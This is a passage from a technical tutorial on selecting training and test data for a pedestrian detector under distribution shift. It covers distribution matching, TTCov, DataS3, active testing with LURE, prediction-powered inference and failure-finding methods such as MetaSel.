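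The team should label its first batch of rainy-night frames at random within the region, because a detector trained on 45 such frames gives unreliable scores. That batch will also show how many frames contain a pedestrian. If pedestrians are rare, the team can choose most of the later frames by EPIG or uncertainty sampling, with a limit on the number from each drive. It should still pick some by the k-2k cover or at random, to catch mistakes the detector makes with confidence. If pedestrians are common and the features are poor, better features will probably help more than a better way of choosing frames.

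## Selecting a training set that matches deployment

Active learning ranks candidates by how much each label should improve the model. A team can instead add the examples that bring the training set's make-up closer to the deployment sample's. This approach, *distribution matching*, doesn't use the detector's predictions, so it doesn't skip regions where the detector is confidently wrong.

### A greedy step with the pedestrian detector

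Suppose the pedestrian team buys its 600 training labels in six batches of 100 frames, each from one region. It measures the mismatch with deployment by the KL divergence, which starts at 0.42. As before, q is a region's share of deployment and n its number of training frames. If a batch adds m frames to a region and raises the total from N to N + 100, the divergence falls by

Σ q × ln((n + m)/n) − ln((N + 100)/N).

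The sum is largest when the batch goes to a region that is common in deployment but has few training frames. The subtracted term is the same for every batch, because 100 extra frames dilute all the existing ones.

| Batch of 100 frames | Sum in the formula | Divergence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rainy night | 0.117 | 0.314 |
| Clear night | 0.044 | 0.387 |
| Rainy day | 0.014 | 0.417 |
| Clear day | 0.007 | 0.425 |

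A *greedy* method takes the best batch at each step and never undoes an earlier choice. Here it first takes two batches of rainy nights and ends with three batches from each night region. The divergence falls to 0.17, and rainy nights rise from 0.5% to 3.6% of the training set.

Under the learning curves assumed earlier, this purchase would lower deployment error to 5.56%, and the best possible division would lower it to 5.55%. The team gets almost the same result without fitting any curves, though the gap would be wider if the removable error were much larger in one night region than in the other. The team can also multiply the deployment shares by its harm weights before it starts buying frames one at a time. It would then choose 480 frames of rainy nights and 120 of clear nights, as in its harm-based plan.

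The team has to give any region with no training frames a small starting count, or the divergence will be infinite. With only four regions, the training set could also match every region's share and still leave out the unlit roads.

### TTCov

Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Coverage*, replace hand-drawn regions with short statements, such as "The road is wet". Their method, TTCov, was developed mainly at NVIDIA for choosing driving clips. It has five steps:

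1. A language model lists situations that a driver may meet, which gives a starting vocabulary of statements.
2. A model that accepts video describes each clip in the deployment sample, and a language model splits the descriptions into simple statements.
3. Language models remove details that don't matter for driving, such as the colour of a car, and merge phrases with the same meaning, such as "stationary" and "stopped".
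4. The target frequency of a statement is the number of deployment clips that contain it, divided by the sum of these counts over all statements.
5. TTCov describes the clips in the pool in the same way. It then adds clips greedily, each time choosing the one that brings the statement frequencies in the training set closest to the target.

The last step uses the same formula as the pedestrian example, with statements in place of regions. Splitting the descriptions matters because two long sentences rarely match, even when both clips show a car stopping for someone crossing the road. The method still depends on what the video model detects. If the model misses pedestrians on unlit roads, TTCov will undercount them in both the deployment sample and the pool.

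Chang and colleagues tested TTCov on a network that plans a car's path. The pool was ten-second clips from the OpenScene driving data, and the test used Navhard, a collection of difficult scenes. The score again combines nine measures of safe and lawful driving. A budget of 1 is the size of Navtrain, a training set curated by hand using labels. The table also includes core-set selection and SSE, which removes clips with repetitive content.

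| Method | Budget 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.95 | 18.76 | 20.15 | 21.95 | 22.95 |
| Core-set | 20.77 | 21.48 | 23.63 | 24.55 | 25.89 |
| SSE | 18.44 | 22.29 | 23.45 | 24.77 | 26.03 |
| TTCov | 20.62 | 23.00 | 24.42 | 25.49 | 26.40 |
| Hand-curated | | | 24.70 | | |

TTCov clearly beat random selection. With a budget of 0.75, it scored as well as random selection did with twice as many clips. Its lead over core-set selection is much less certain. At a budget of 1, the difference is 0.79 points, about one standard error given the spread across three training runs, and at half that budget core-set selection was slightly ahead. TTCov had the highest average at the other four budgets, so a small real advantage is plausible.

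The advantage was larger when the target was narrow. In a second test, Chang and colleagues added one city at a time to the target, starting with Pittsburgh and then Las Vegas. TTCov kept the clips it had already chosen and added more for each new city.

| Method | Pittsburgh, after round 1 | Pittsburgh, after round 2 | Las Vegas, after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core-set | 15.72 | 20.29 | 29.69 |
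| SSE | 15.78 | 19.91 | 31.18 |
| TTCov | 20.23 | 21.94 | 38.11 |

Core-set selection and SSE select clips to represent the whole pool, so they could not favour the target city. In the first round, TTCov chose more than three times as many clips from Pittsburgh as they did. Simply taking clips recorded in the target city might have achieved much of the same gain, but the comparison did not include this method.

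In both tests, Navhard supplied the clips that set the target as well as the test scenes. TTCov had no access to the correct answers, but it chose its training data to suit the test scenes, using information the other methods did not have. The scores therefore show how well the method works when a team already has the inputs it cares about. They are weaker evidence about new scenes from the same cities. A team that wants a fair test should divide its deployment sample by drive, use one part to set the target, and draw its test examples from the other.

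### Is an exact match the right aim?

Among the main methods, those that matched deployment more closely had better driving scores. The KL divergence was 0.60 for random selection, 0.34 for core-set selection and 0.15 for TTCov. But Chang and colleagues raised the score further by making the match slightly worse.

They did this by giving rare statements extra weight in the target. If a statement appeared in a fraction f of deployment clips, and f was below a threshold t, they multiplied its frequency by √(t/f) and then rescaled all the frequencies. Before rescaling, with a threshold of 10%, a statement found in 1% of clips gets about three times its original weight.

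| Threshold for extra weight | KL divergence from deployment | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 24.42 |
| 0.1% | 0.16 | 23.90 |
| 1% | 0.18 | 25.39 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 26.15 |

The best score, 26.15, is higher than the hand-curated set's and close to TTCov's score with 50% more clips. It may be slightly inflated, because Chang and colleagues compared the thresholds on the test scenes. Navhard also consists of difficult scenes, where training on rare events is especially likely to help.

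Diminishing returns explain why a rare region can deserve more than its share. A region's frequency determines how much its error counts, but each further label there reduces the error by less. Suppose a region's removable error is b × n^(−a), with the same exponent a for every region. Rolf and colleagues prove that the training shares with the lowest deployment error are then proportional to

(q × b)^(1/(1 + a)).

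Exact matching would make the number of labels in each region proportional to q. With a = 1/2, the exponent in the formula is 2/3, which narrows the differences between common and rare regions. A region also gets more labels if it has a larger b, meaning more removable error at a given number of labels. The table applies the formula to the pedestrian detector, assuming the team could choose a whole new training set of 9,600 frames.

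| Region | Share of deployment | Best training share if b is equal everywhere | Best training share with the detector's learning curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 50% | 41% | 28% |
| Rainy day | 20% | 22% | 22% |
| Clear night | 20% | 22% | 31% |
| Rainy night | 10% | 14% | 19% |

Rainy nights should make up almost twice as large a share of the training set as they do of deployment. Compared with a training set that matches deployment exactly, this would lower the rainy-night error from 15.9% to 14.8% and raise the clear-day error from 2.1% to 2.3%. Overall deployment error would fall only from 4.9% to 4.8%, so most of the benefit goes to people who are out on rainy nights.

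Exact matching can also leave a rare region with too few labels to learn from. If 1% of deployment frames show unlit roads in the rain, a perfectly matched set of 600 frames contains only six such frames, even though their density ratio is 1.

Other theoretical work has found that a mismatch can help. González and Abu-Mostafa (2015), in *Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones*, showed that it can do so whatever function the model has to learn. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Shift is Good*, studied data made up of several components, like the detector's regions. They found that mismatched proportions can improve test performance in many settings, even when learning about one component doesn't help with the others.

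The value of mismatched examples depends on the direction of the mismatch. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) analyses a form of linear regression in which examples from a shifted distribution can be worth more than the same number from the target, if they put more weight on patterns that the target data reveal only slowly. When they put less weight on those patterns, the learner needs far more of them. By this reasoning, extra clear-day frames would not substitute for rainy-night frames.

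*Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) objects that earlier results of this kind held the learning method fixed, so the mismatch between training and test data may only have made up for a method poorly suited to matched data. This objection matters for the theory, but less for a team that has already settled on a detector and a training procedure.

A team should be wary of calculating the extra weight too precisely. Rolf and colleagues fitted learning curves to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews and used them to choose the mix of two genres that would minimise the larger of the two losses. Across ten different pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre in a new training set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost zero to 82%.

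The average loss in their five data sets hardly changed over a wide middle range of mixes, although the losses of individual groups could change considerably. A team without reliable curves can therefore start with shares proportional to q^(2/3), which gives rainy nights 14%, and set a minimum count for each region that matters for safety.

### Selecting from data that already have labels

Matching can also mean leaving out labelled examples that do not resemble deployment. *DataS3* (Hulkund, Maalouf and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for testing whether this helps. It covers five applications: identifying animals in camera-trap photographs, identifying street trees, recognising everyday objects, predicting a car's steering angle, and finding fish in underwater video. Each application has a large labelled pool and four deployments, such as one city or one stretch of sea. The selection methods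 also receive a small sample from the deployment, with or without labels.

For comparison, Hulkund and colleagues chose subsets using expert knowledge and information that the methods did not have, such as where each image came from. The average size of these subsets ranged from 4% of the pool for everyday objects to 20% for fish. In the main experiments, training on them gave better results than training on the whole pool in 18 of the 20 deployments, though often by only a few points.

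Two simple methods chose training images from the pool using only the unlabelled deployment images. One kept pool images that were similar enough to the deployment images, and the other kept the clusters of pool images nearest to them. In 13 of the 20 deployments, neither method did better than training on the whole pool. The table shows some of the results. Higher is better for accuracy and the fish-detection score, and lower is better for the steering error.

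| Deployment | Whole pool | Expert subset | Similar images | Nearest clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees in Surrey, Canada (accuracy) | 35% | 86% | 38% | 39% |
| Trees in Calgary (accuracy) | 48% | 86% | 11% | 14% |
| Fish in the Gulf of Mexico (detection score) | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Steering in Boston (squared error) | 0.050 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Steering in Holland Village, Singapore (squared error) | 0.021 | 0.049 | 0.15 | 0.042 |

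These are the best results for each method over several settings, so a team that had to choose the settings in advance would probably do worse. *Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining* (2026) treats similarity to a reference set as a proven way of selecting data, citing its success in training language models and reconstructing MRI scans. The DataS3 results suggest that this success may not carry over to a specific deployment. For steering, the expert subset was the data recorded in the same district, and it beat both similarity methods in three of the four districts, so recorded conditions can be a better guide for selecting data than general-purpose image features.

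The benefit also depends on how the model is trained. When Hulkund and colleagues kept a pretrained network's features fixed and trained only a linear model on top, the expert subsets beat the whole pool only for the trees.

At one group of camera traps, a network trained on 302 labelled images from the deployment reached 78% accuracy, compared with 34% for training on the whole pool of 130,000 images and 49% for training on the best subset. This was unusual, and in most deployments training only on the few hundred or few thousand local labels gave worse results than training on the pool. Hulkund and colleagues did not test combining local labels with the pool, which is what the pedestrian team would do.

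Leaving out near-duplicates can matter as much as matching the target data. For a 2024 competition, Chang, Long and colleagues chose 8,000 images from a labelled pool of 176,491 to train a vehicle detector for fixed street cameras (*Classifier Guided Cluster Density Reduction for Dataset Selection*). They grouped the pool into clusters and kept those that reduced the maximum mean discrepancy from the target images. They then thinned out nearly identical images, using a classifier to keep whichever looked more like the target.

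Random selection from the pool scored 13.6 on a standard detection measure, and the full method scored 22.2. Matching clusters and then discarding images at random scored 18.0. Thinning near-duplicates instead of discarding images at random raised the score to 21.7, and the classifier added only the last 0.5 points. Random images from COCO, one of the seven collections in the pool, scored 19.7, so choosing a suitable source was enough to gain 6.1 of the 8.6 points.

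The pedestrian team should not discard clear-day frames just to match deployment. If it bought 300 frames for each night region, the largest exactly matched training set would contain 3,450 of its 9,600 frames. On the assumed learning curves, deployment error would be 6.0% with that set and 5.6% with all the frames. Those curves assume that clear-day frames do not raise error in other regions, which DataS3 shows is not always true. The team can check by training the detector on each set and comparing the results on held-out training frames, weighted to match deployment.

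### Saving labels or saving training time

A selection method can reduce labelling costs only if it chooses examples before anyone labels them. If it requires labels for the whole pool, the team has already paid for them, and the method can only shorten training or improve the model.

| Method | What it needs for each pool example | Can it save labels? |
|---|---|---|
| TTCov | Video | Yes |
| Similar images or nearest clusters | Image | Yes, but the results are unreliable |
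| Cluster matching and thinning | Image | Yes |
| Selection by place, time or weather | Recorded conditions | Yes |
| Matching class frequencies | Label | No |
| CRAFT | Reference translation | No |

Matching class frequencies did better than using the whole pool in all eight camera-trap and tree deployments in DataS3, but it requires a label for every pool image and the class frequencies in deployment. *CRAFT* (2026) selects sentence pairs for training translation systems. It first matches the distribution of source sentences and then, for each type of source sentence, picks translations close to those in a validation set. The pedestrian team could likewise match the regions first and then choose frames within each one, but it would have to choose those frames without their labels.

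The published experiments mostly measure savings in training data, not in labelling costs. The planner in the TTCov tests learned to imitate recorded driving, so each clip already contained its label, the recorded path. TTCov should also reduce labelling costs where people have to supply the labels, because it selects clips from the video alone, but the team would need to subtract the cost of describing every clip in the pool from those savings.

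DataS3 has the opposite limitation, because its main results compare each subset with the whole labelled pool, which is the wrong baseline for a team that cannot afford to label the pool. For the trees in Surrey, training on the 44,000 images chosen by the similar-images method worked slightly better than training on all 781,000. The main results do not show whether the method also beats 44,000 images chosen at random, which a team paying for labels would want to know.

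For the pedestrian team, training on 9,600 frames is cheap and labels are the main expense. It should therefore select frames by weather, time and lighting, which it can record without labelling, and thin out near-duplicates before the frames are labelled. TTCov becomes more attractive when the pool is too large to sort by a few recorded conditions, or when the important differences between clips are in what other road users are doing.

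## Choosing test examples to estimate deployment error

The pedestrian team has planned its 600 training labels, and the other 400 are for testing. The team can use these to estimate deployment error, or to find as many failures as possible so that developers can fix them. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) calls the first use assessment testing and the second debug testing.

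### Why suspected failures overstate the error

Suppose the team has 10,000 unlabelled deployment frames, and the detector is wrong on 700 of them. A score based on the detector's uncertainty marks 1,000 frames as suspicious.

| Group | Frames | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| Other | 9,000 | 300 | 3.3% |
| All | 10,000 | 700 | 7% |

If the team labels 200 suspicious frames, it will find about 80 errors, compared with 14 in 200 random frames. Those errors are very useful for debugging, but the raw error rate of 40% is almost six times the deployment error. Adding ordinary frames does not remove the bias. With 100 suspicious and 100 ordinary frames, the team would find about 43 errors and report 22%.

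The team can correct the estimate from the mixed sample by weighting each group's error rate by its share of deployment: 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 3.3% = 7%. It cannot do this with the sample drawn only from suspicious frames, because the other 9,000 frames, which contain 300 of the errors, could not be selected.

Such samples also distort comparisons between models. If the team keeps only the 80 frames on which the old detector failed, the old detector's error on them is 100%, and almost any new detector will look better. The new detector may still make just as many errors on other frames.

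### Sampling with unequal probabilities

The team can favour suspicious frames and still get an unbiased estimate, provided that every frame on which the detector could be wrong has a known, positive chance of selection. Write π(x) for the density from which the team draws its test inputs, and ℓᵢ for the loss on the i-th of n draws. The estimate is

(1/n) Σ [p_dep(xᵢ) / π(xᵢ)] × ℓᵢ.

The same importance-weighting identity applies here, with the team's sampling density in place of the development density. If the team samples from a pool of N random deployment frames, frame i has weight 1/(Nπᵢ), where πᵢ is its probability of selection on each draw. A frame with twice the average probability therefore counts half as much as a frame with the average probability. Unlike the density ratios for the old labels, these weights are exact, because the team set the probabilities.

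The best probabilities are those that minimise the variance. Let m(x) be the expected squared loss at x and R the deployment error. The variance is

(1/n) × [∫ p_dep(x)² m(x) / π(x) dx − R²].

Only the integral depends on π. Adding a little probability at x lowers the integral in proportion to p_dep(x)² m(x) / π(x)². At the optimum this gain is the same everywhere, since otherwise the team could improve the estimate by moving probability from one place to another. It follows that

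π(x) is proportional to p_dep(x) × √m(x).

For an error rate, the loss is 0 or 1 and equals its own square, so m(x) is the chance of an error. A frame with a 25% chance of an error should then be five times as likely to be drawn as a frame with a 1% chance, even though an error is 25 times as likely.

The table applies this to the detector, using only the regional error rates to predict errors.

| Region | Share of deployment | Error rate | Share of draws, proportional to expected errors | Share of draws, best rule | Weight under the best rule |
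|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 50% | 2% | 14% | 30% | 1.65 |
| Rainy day | 20% | 5% | 14% | 19% | 1.04 |
| Clear night | 20% | 10% | 29% | 27% | 0.74 |
| Rainy night | 10% | 30% | 43% | 23% | 0.43 |

With 400 labels and without the old test set, the best rule gives a standard error of 1.11 points. Random labelling from deployment and drawing in proportion to expected errors both give 1.28. These two are exactly equal whatever the regional error rates, as long as none is zero. Drawing in proportion to expected errors lets the team find more errors, but the rare errors from clear days have a weight of 3.5, which cancels the benefit.

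Neyman allocation, which fixes the number of labels in each region, gives 1.10 points from the same 400 labels. Unequal probabilities are therefore worth using only if the team can predict which frames within a region have errors. Even the suspicion score above, which flags 400 of the 700 errors, would reduce the labels needed by only about 28%.

### What a poor guess does

The estimate stays unbiased when the predicted losses are wrong, but its variance can become much larger. Suppose 1% of deployment frames show people on unlit roads, and the detector confidently misses half of them. The team trusts that confidence and draws these frames at a twentieth of their natural rate, so each sampled frame has a weight of 20.

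These frames contribute 0.5 points to the true deployment error. In 400 draws, the team has about a 90% chance of finding none of these errors, and its estimate will then be about half a point too low on average. Each error it does find adds 5 points to the estimate. The unlit roads alone therefore contribute a standard error of 1.6 points, more than the standard error of the whole survey under the best rule. With random labelling, they would have contributed only 0.35 points.

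A simple safeguard against confident mistakes is to make half of the draws at random from deployment and the other half by predicted loss. No frame can then have a weight above 2. In the regional example, this raises the standard error only from 1.11 to 1.15 points.

### Active testing

In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) used a second model, called a *surrogate*, to predict the tested model's loss on each input. The surrogate estimates the probability of each possible label. For an error rate, the expected loss is one minus the probability the surrogate gives to the tested model's answer. The team draws an input with probability proportional to its expected loss, has it labelled, and can retrain the surrogate before the next draw.

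Sampling in proportion to the expected loss is ideal only if the loss at each input is certain; otherwise, the square-root rule above is better. Kossen and colleagues also give every input a minimum chance of selection, which limits the weights when the surrogate is wrong.

There is no reason to pay for the same label twice, so active testing draws without replacement. This changes the probabilities, because the pool shrinks after each draw. The correction comes from a 2021 paper by Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth and goes by the name LURE, for *levelled unbiased risk estimator*. For M labels from a pool of N inputs, the estimate is the average of vₘ × ℓₘ, where

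vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) πₘ) − 1].

Here πₘ is the team's probability of choosing the m-th input from those still unlabelled. Under random labelling, πₘ is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. If the team labels the whole pool, M equals N and every weight is 1, so the estimate is exactly the pool's error rate. With 400 labels from 10,000 frames, a frame drawn at twice the random rate has a weight of 0.52 if it is drawn first and 0.50 if it is drawn last.

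In tests on image classifiers trained on 50,000 pictures, the surrogate was a group of separately trained networks. Active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random labelling to reach the same precision on Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing pictures, and CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. It needed about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Most of these tests estimated the logarithmic loss, which a few confident mistakes can dominate, but the reduction in labels was similar when estimating accuracy on CIFAR-10.

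The choice of surrogate mattered a great deal. For a network trained on 250 clothing pictures, sampling by its own uncertainty was worse than random labelling. The best surrogate in that test was a random forest, a different kind of model that was no better at the task. A surrogate that makes different mistakes can expose inputs on which the tested model is confidently wrong, which is impossible when the surrogate's predictions are the model's own.

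Acquisition functions from active learning are not suited to choosing test examples. BALD, for example, gives the blurred shape a score of zero, but the detector will keep making errors on such shapes in deployment, so an estimate of its error should include them. In a comparison on the clothing pictures, selecting examples by BALD score gave less precise estimates than selecting them by plain uncertainty.

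After retraining, the team can reuse an actively chosen test set with its original weights. The estimate for the new detector is still unbiased if the team didn't use the test labels in the retraining. It may be less precise, since the team chose the frames to suit the old detector's errors.

### Results for large language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes too much compute when the surrogate is a large language model. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, gave a language model a few labelled examples in its prompt, then used it as the surrogate without updating it further. On four text-classification tasks, with up to 400 labels, their method lowered the squared error of the estimated loss by a median of 32% compared with labelling examples at random. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for testing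 a model ten times its size.

Squared error is roughly proportional to one over the number of labels, so a 32% reduction means that about a third fewer labels would give the same error. However, a 70-billion-parameter surrogate did badly when used to test the same model on movie-review sentences, because wrong labels in the data produced very high losses where the surrogate had predicted low ones. Of the 45 examples with the highest losses, 75% were mislabelled, and the problem disappeared once Berrada and colleagues filtered out high-loss examples. A team should have a second person check any label that has a large effect on the estimate.

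The same paper estimates precision from a single test by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses with replacement and measuring how much their average varies. Nominal 95% intervals built this way contained the true squared error of the estimate 88% of the time, and about 94% of the time in most runs with at least 100 labels. But resampling can't reveal errors that are missing from the sample. In nine out of ten tests, the unlit roads would contribute no errors and the interval would be misleadingly narrow.

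Test examples are harder to choose when answers are free text or the answer options vary. In *Generative Active Testing*, Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026) turned each multiple-choice question into a true-or-false statement built from the model's second-ranked answer, then sampled questions according to the model's uncertainty about the statement. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of medical questions and one of science questions. Averaged over budgets from 5% to 50% of the pool, their best sampling rule reduced squared error by about 40%.

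That figure is for the best of nine rules, only two of which beat random labelling overall. Sampling by the model's raw uncertainty had almost twice the error of random labelling, and the worst rule had 47 times the error. A team that had to pick a rule in advance could easily have ended up with a less precise estimate than random labelling would have given.

Liu and colleagues found that LURE did no better than labelling randomly chosen examples on any of four benchmarks where models wrote out their answers. They tried two measures of uncertainty, one based on the words of the answer and one on its meaning. They attribute the result to the weights, which become very large when the surrogate is confident and the tested model is wrong. The type of loss may also matter, because scoring answers as right or wrong leaves less to gain than the logarithmic loss used in the earlier study.

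Their alternative uses the Neyman-style allocation described earlier and groups questions by how much a smaller model's answers vary in meaning. It never gives a question a tiny chance of selection, so a confident mistake cannot receive a huge weight. The table shows how many labels each method needed for the same precision.

| Benchmark | Random labelling | Grouped by the smaller model | Saving |
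|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (57 academic subjects) | 200 | 144 | 28% |
| MMLU-Pro (reasoning in many fields) | 340 | 266 | 22% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 22 | 27% |
| MMBench (questions about images) | 80 | 68 | 15% |

These savings are modest but dependable, and a team that already divides its labels by region can get them with little extra work. They require answers that a program can reliably mark as right or wrong, and a cheap model that does poorly on many of the same questions as the model being tested.

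### Combining a judge with human labels

A surrogate can also supply labels. The car company might have a large image model that is too slow to run in a car but can label recorded frames cheaply. Such a model is often called a *judge*. Its labels contain mistakes, so an estimate of the detector's error based on them will be biased.

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a few human labels to correct that bias. Let ℓᵢ be 1 if the detector is wrong according to the human label and 0 otherwise, and let ĵᵢ be the same quantity according to the judge. With N frames in total and n human labels drawn at random from them, the estimate is

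(1/N) Σ ĵᵢ over all frames + (1/n) Σ (ℓᵢ − ĵᵢ) over the human-labelled frames.

The left-hand term is precise because N is large. The right-hand term measures the judge's average error, so the total is unbiased however bad the judge is.

Suppose the judge labels 20,000 deployment frames and finds the detector wrong on 6.0% of them. People label a random sample of 400 of these frames, with the following results.

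| | Detector wrong by human label | Detector right by human label |
|---|---|---|
| Detector wrong by judge's label | 20 | 4 |
| Detector right by judge's label | 10 | 366 |

The judge missed ten errors and reported four that were not there, so the correction adds (10 − 4)/400, or 1.5 points, and the estimate is 7.5% with a standard error of 0.95 points. The 400 human labels alone would also give 7.5%, but with a standard error of 1.32 points. Reaching 0.95 points without the judge would take about 770 human labels.

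The gain depends on how often the judge's verdict agrees with the human one. If the judge reported errors on a random 6% of frames, the standard error would rise to about 1.8 points, higher than without the judge. The team can avoid this by multiplying all the judge's verdicts by a factor between 0 and 1, which it estimates from the labelled frames. A factor of 0 leaves only the human labels. The judge also must not have been trained on the labels used to correct it.

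*Active statistical inference*, which Zrnic and Candès proposed in 2024, combines this correction with unequal probabilities. If frame i has a probability πᵢ of receiving a human label, the correction becomes

(1/N) Σ (ℓᵢ − ĵᵢ)/πᵢ over the human-labelled frames.

The best probabilities are now proportional to the square root of the expected squared difference between ℓᵢ and ĵᵢ. More human labels therefore go to frames where the judge is unreliable, even where the detector is accurate. For example, a blurred frame on which the judge is unreliable should have a higher probability than a clear frame on which it easily identifies the detector's mistake. As before, every frame needs a minimum probability, in case the judge has high confidence in a wrong answer.

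Leaving out the correction is risky. Berrada and colleagues also tested an estimator that calculates loss from the surrogate's predicted labels. With a fixed surrogate, it did well in one setting but was much less accurate than LURE in the others.

### Finding failures

Debug testing does not require a representative sample, so the team can label the frames most likely to be failures. *MetaSel*, by Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2025), is designed for a model trained on one distribution and then fine-tuned on a small labelled set from another. It compares the model's outputs before and after fine-tuning. If the outputs differ for an input, the input probably lies where fine-tuning moved the boundary between classes, and the fine-tuned model is more likely to be wrong there.

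MetaSel is a small network that predicts the chance of an error on each input. It uses both models' raw scores for each class, the differences between those scores, whether the predicted labels agree, and how unusual the input is for each model. It learns from the labelled fine-tuning data and from older test examples that resemble the new distribution. The team then labels the inputs with the highest predicted chance of an error.

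Abbasishahkoo and colleagues compared MetaSel with ten other methods on 68 fine-tuned image classifiers. They created the shifts artificially, for example by adding noise to small pictures or changing their brightness or contrast. They scored each method by dividing the number of errors it found by the largest number it could have found within the labelling budget, so a perfect method scores 1.

At medium levels of corruption, with budgets of 1% to 10% of the test inputs, MetaSel closed on average 28% to 33% of the gap between the best competing method's score and a perfect score. Closing 30% of the gap would raise a score of 0.80 to 0.86, for example. The best competitor changed from case to case, so no other single method was as dependable. MetaSel never scored below 0.61, while the most frequent runner-up sometimes fell below 0.3. MetaSel's advantage held under weaker and stronger corruption.

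When the budget is smaller than the total number of errors, a score of 0.61 means the model was wrong on 61% of the selected inputs. This raw error rate overstates deployment error more when the selection method is better at finding failures.

The pedestrian team could try MetaSel after fine-tuning its detector, but the published tests used 6,000 to 20,000 labelled images from the new distribution, and the team has only 600 new training labels. With so few labels, MetaSel might learn little about errors on rainy nights. The published tests also do not cover natural changes such as real rain.

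Testers often look for failures so that they can retrain the model, but the inputs that reveal the most failures may not be the best ones to train on. In *An Empirical Study on Data Distribution-Aware Test Selection for Deep Learning Enhancement*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022) measured accuracy after retraining instead of counting failures. They retrained 71,280 models, using three image datasets, two text datasets, six selection rules and budgets of 1% to 10%, and varied the share of unfamiliar data from 0% to 100%.

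No rule was best in every case. When more than 70% of the new data were unfamiliar, random selection did best, probably because a model's uncertainty is unreliable on inputs unlike its training data. Hu and colleagues therefore proposed a rule called DAT, which separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, then selects the most uncertain familiar inputs and a representative sample of the unfamiliar ones. On natural shifts, its accuracy gain over the other rules was as high as 30%, but typically smaller.

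They also compared retraining on the new labels alone with retraining on the old and new labels together. When all the new data were unfamiliar and the budget was 10%, using only the new labels raised accuracy on the new data by 48 points but lowered it on the original data by 30 points. Retraining on both sets barely changed accuracy on the original data and, in 397 of 550 comparisons, did at least as well on the new data as using the new labels alone. This is another reason for the pedestrian team to keep its clear-day frames.

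Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, warn that methods that search for failures while ignoring how often an input occurs can use up the budget on unrealistic or very rare cases. Fixing these may hardly change the error people experience. The team can weight its suspicion scores by the density ratio, as in active learning, or check that each group of failures occurs in the deployment sample.

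### Testing by operational profile

Software engineers have long tested programs according to an *operational profile*, the expected frequency of each kind of use. For a machine-learning model, this is the deployment distribution. A tester who draws cases from the profile can estimate reliability directly from the results, but may need a very large number of labels to show that a rare error stays below an acceptable rate.

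Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, try to get more from each label. Their model divides the input space into many small cells and estimates

deployment error = Σ (profile share of the cell) × (chance of an error within the cell).

The tester estimates the profile shares from the density of collected inputs, which need no labels. To find the chance of an error in a cell, the tester generates many inputs inside it and counts how often the classifier's answer differs from the cell's correct label. One labelled example per cell is enough if all inputs in the cell have the same correct label. Zhao and colleagues try to ensure this by making the cells smaller than the shortest distance between two examples with different labels. If a cell still contains conflicting labels, they count every input in it as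 an error.

Most cells contain no data, so there is no label to compare with. For these cells, the method uses the classifier's most common answer to random inputs from the cell as the label. This assumes that the classifier beats random guessing in every cell. If it gives the same wrong answer throughout a cell, that answer becomes the label and the method reports zero error for that cell. For example, it would report zero error on unlit roads for a detector that misses every person there.

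The published results give some reason for concern. The table shows three artificial data sets with two input variables.

| Data set | Error on test data | Error estimated from cells |
|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.0% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

The method assumes that the data represent the operational profile, in which case both columns should estimate the same quantity. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the classifiers' robustness to small changes in their inputs. But the columns differ tenfold for the sparse data and only slightly for the dense data, a pattern one would also expect if votes in empty cells missed errors.

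The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input variables, so the method cannot cover all possible images. Dong and colleagues extend it by compressing images to a few features, estimating the profile over those features, and testing small neighbourhoods around a sample of real images. They applied this to object recognition by a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground robot. The extension avoids most of the empty cells, but it provides no information about regions where nobody has collected an image.

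The method helps check whether small disturbances, such as sensor noise, change the detector's answers near labelled frames. It cannot replace labelling data in a region that has no labels. Any report based on it should state what share of the profile lies in cells without labelled data and count those cells as unknown.

### Matching the method to the aim

The pedestrian team should keep its 400 test labels for estimating deployment error and draw them at random within each region. If it has a good judge, it can add a prediction-powered correction without changing the sample. Labels for finding failures should come from the training budget, since those frames are most useful for retraining, and the team should record them separately from the test labels.

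| Aim | Selection rule | Estimator | What the team may report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate deployment error with few assumptions | Random from deployment | Plain error rate | Deployment error with an interval |
| Estimate deployment error and regional errors | Fixed numbers by region, random within each | Regional error rates weighted by deployment shares | Both kinds of error, with intervals |
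| Estimate deployment error with good predictions of the loss | Known unequal probabilities, with a minimum for every frame | Weighted average, using LURE if drawn without replacement | Deployment error with an interval, and the largest weights |
| Estimate deployment error with a judge | Random human labels, with the judge's labels for all frames | Judge's average plus the human correction | Deployment error with an interval, and the number of human labels |
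| Find failures | Highest predicted chance of an error, as in MetaSel | None | The number and kinds of failures found, but no deployment error |
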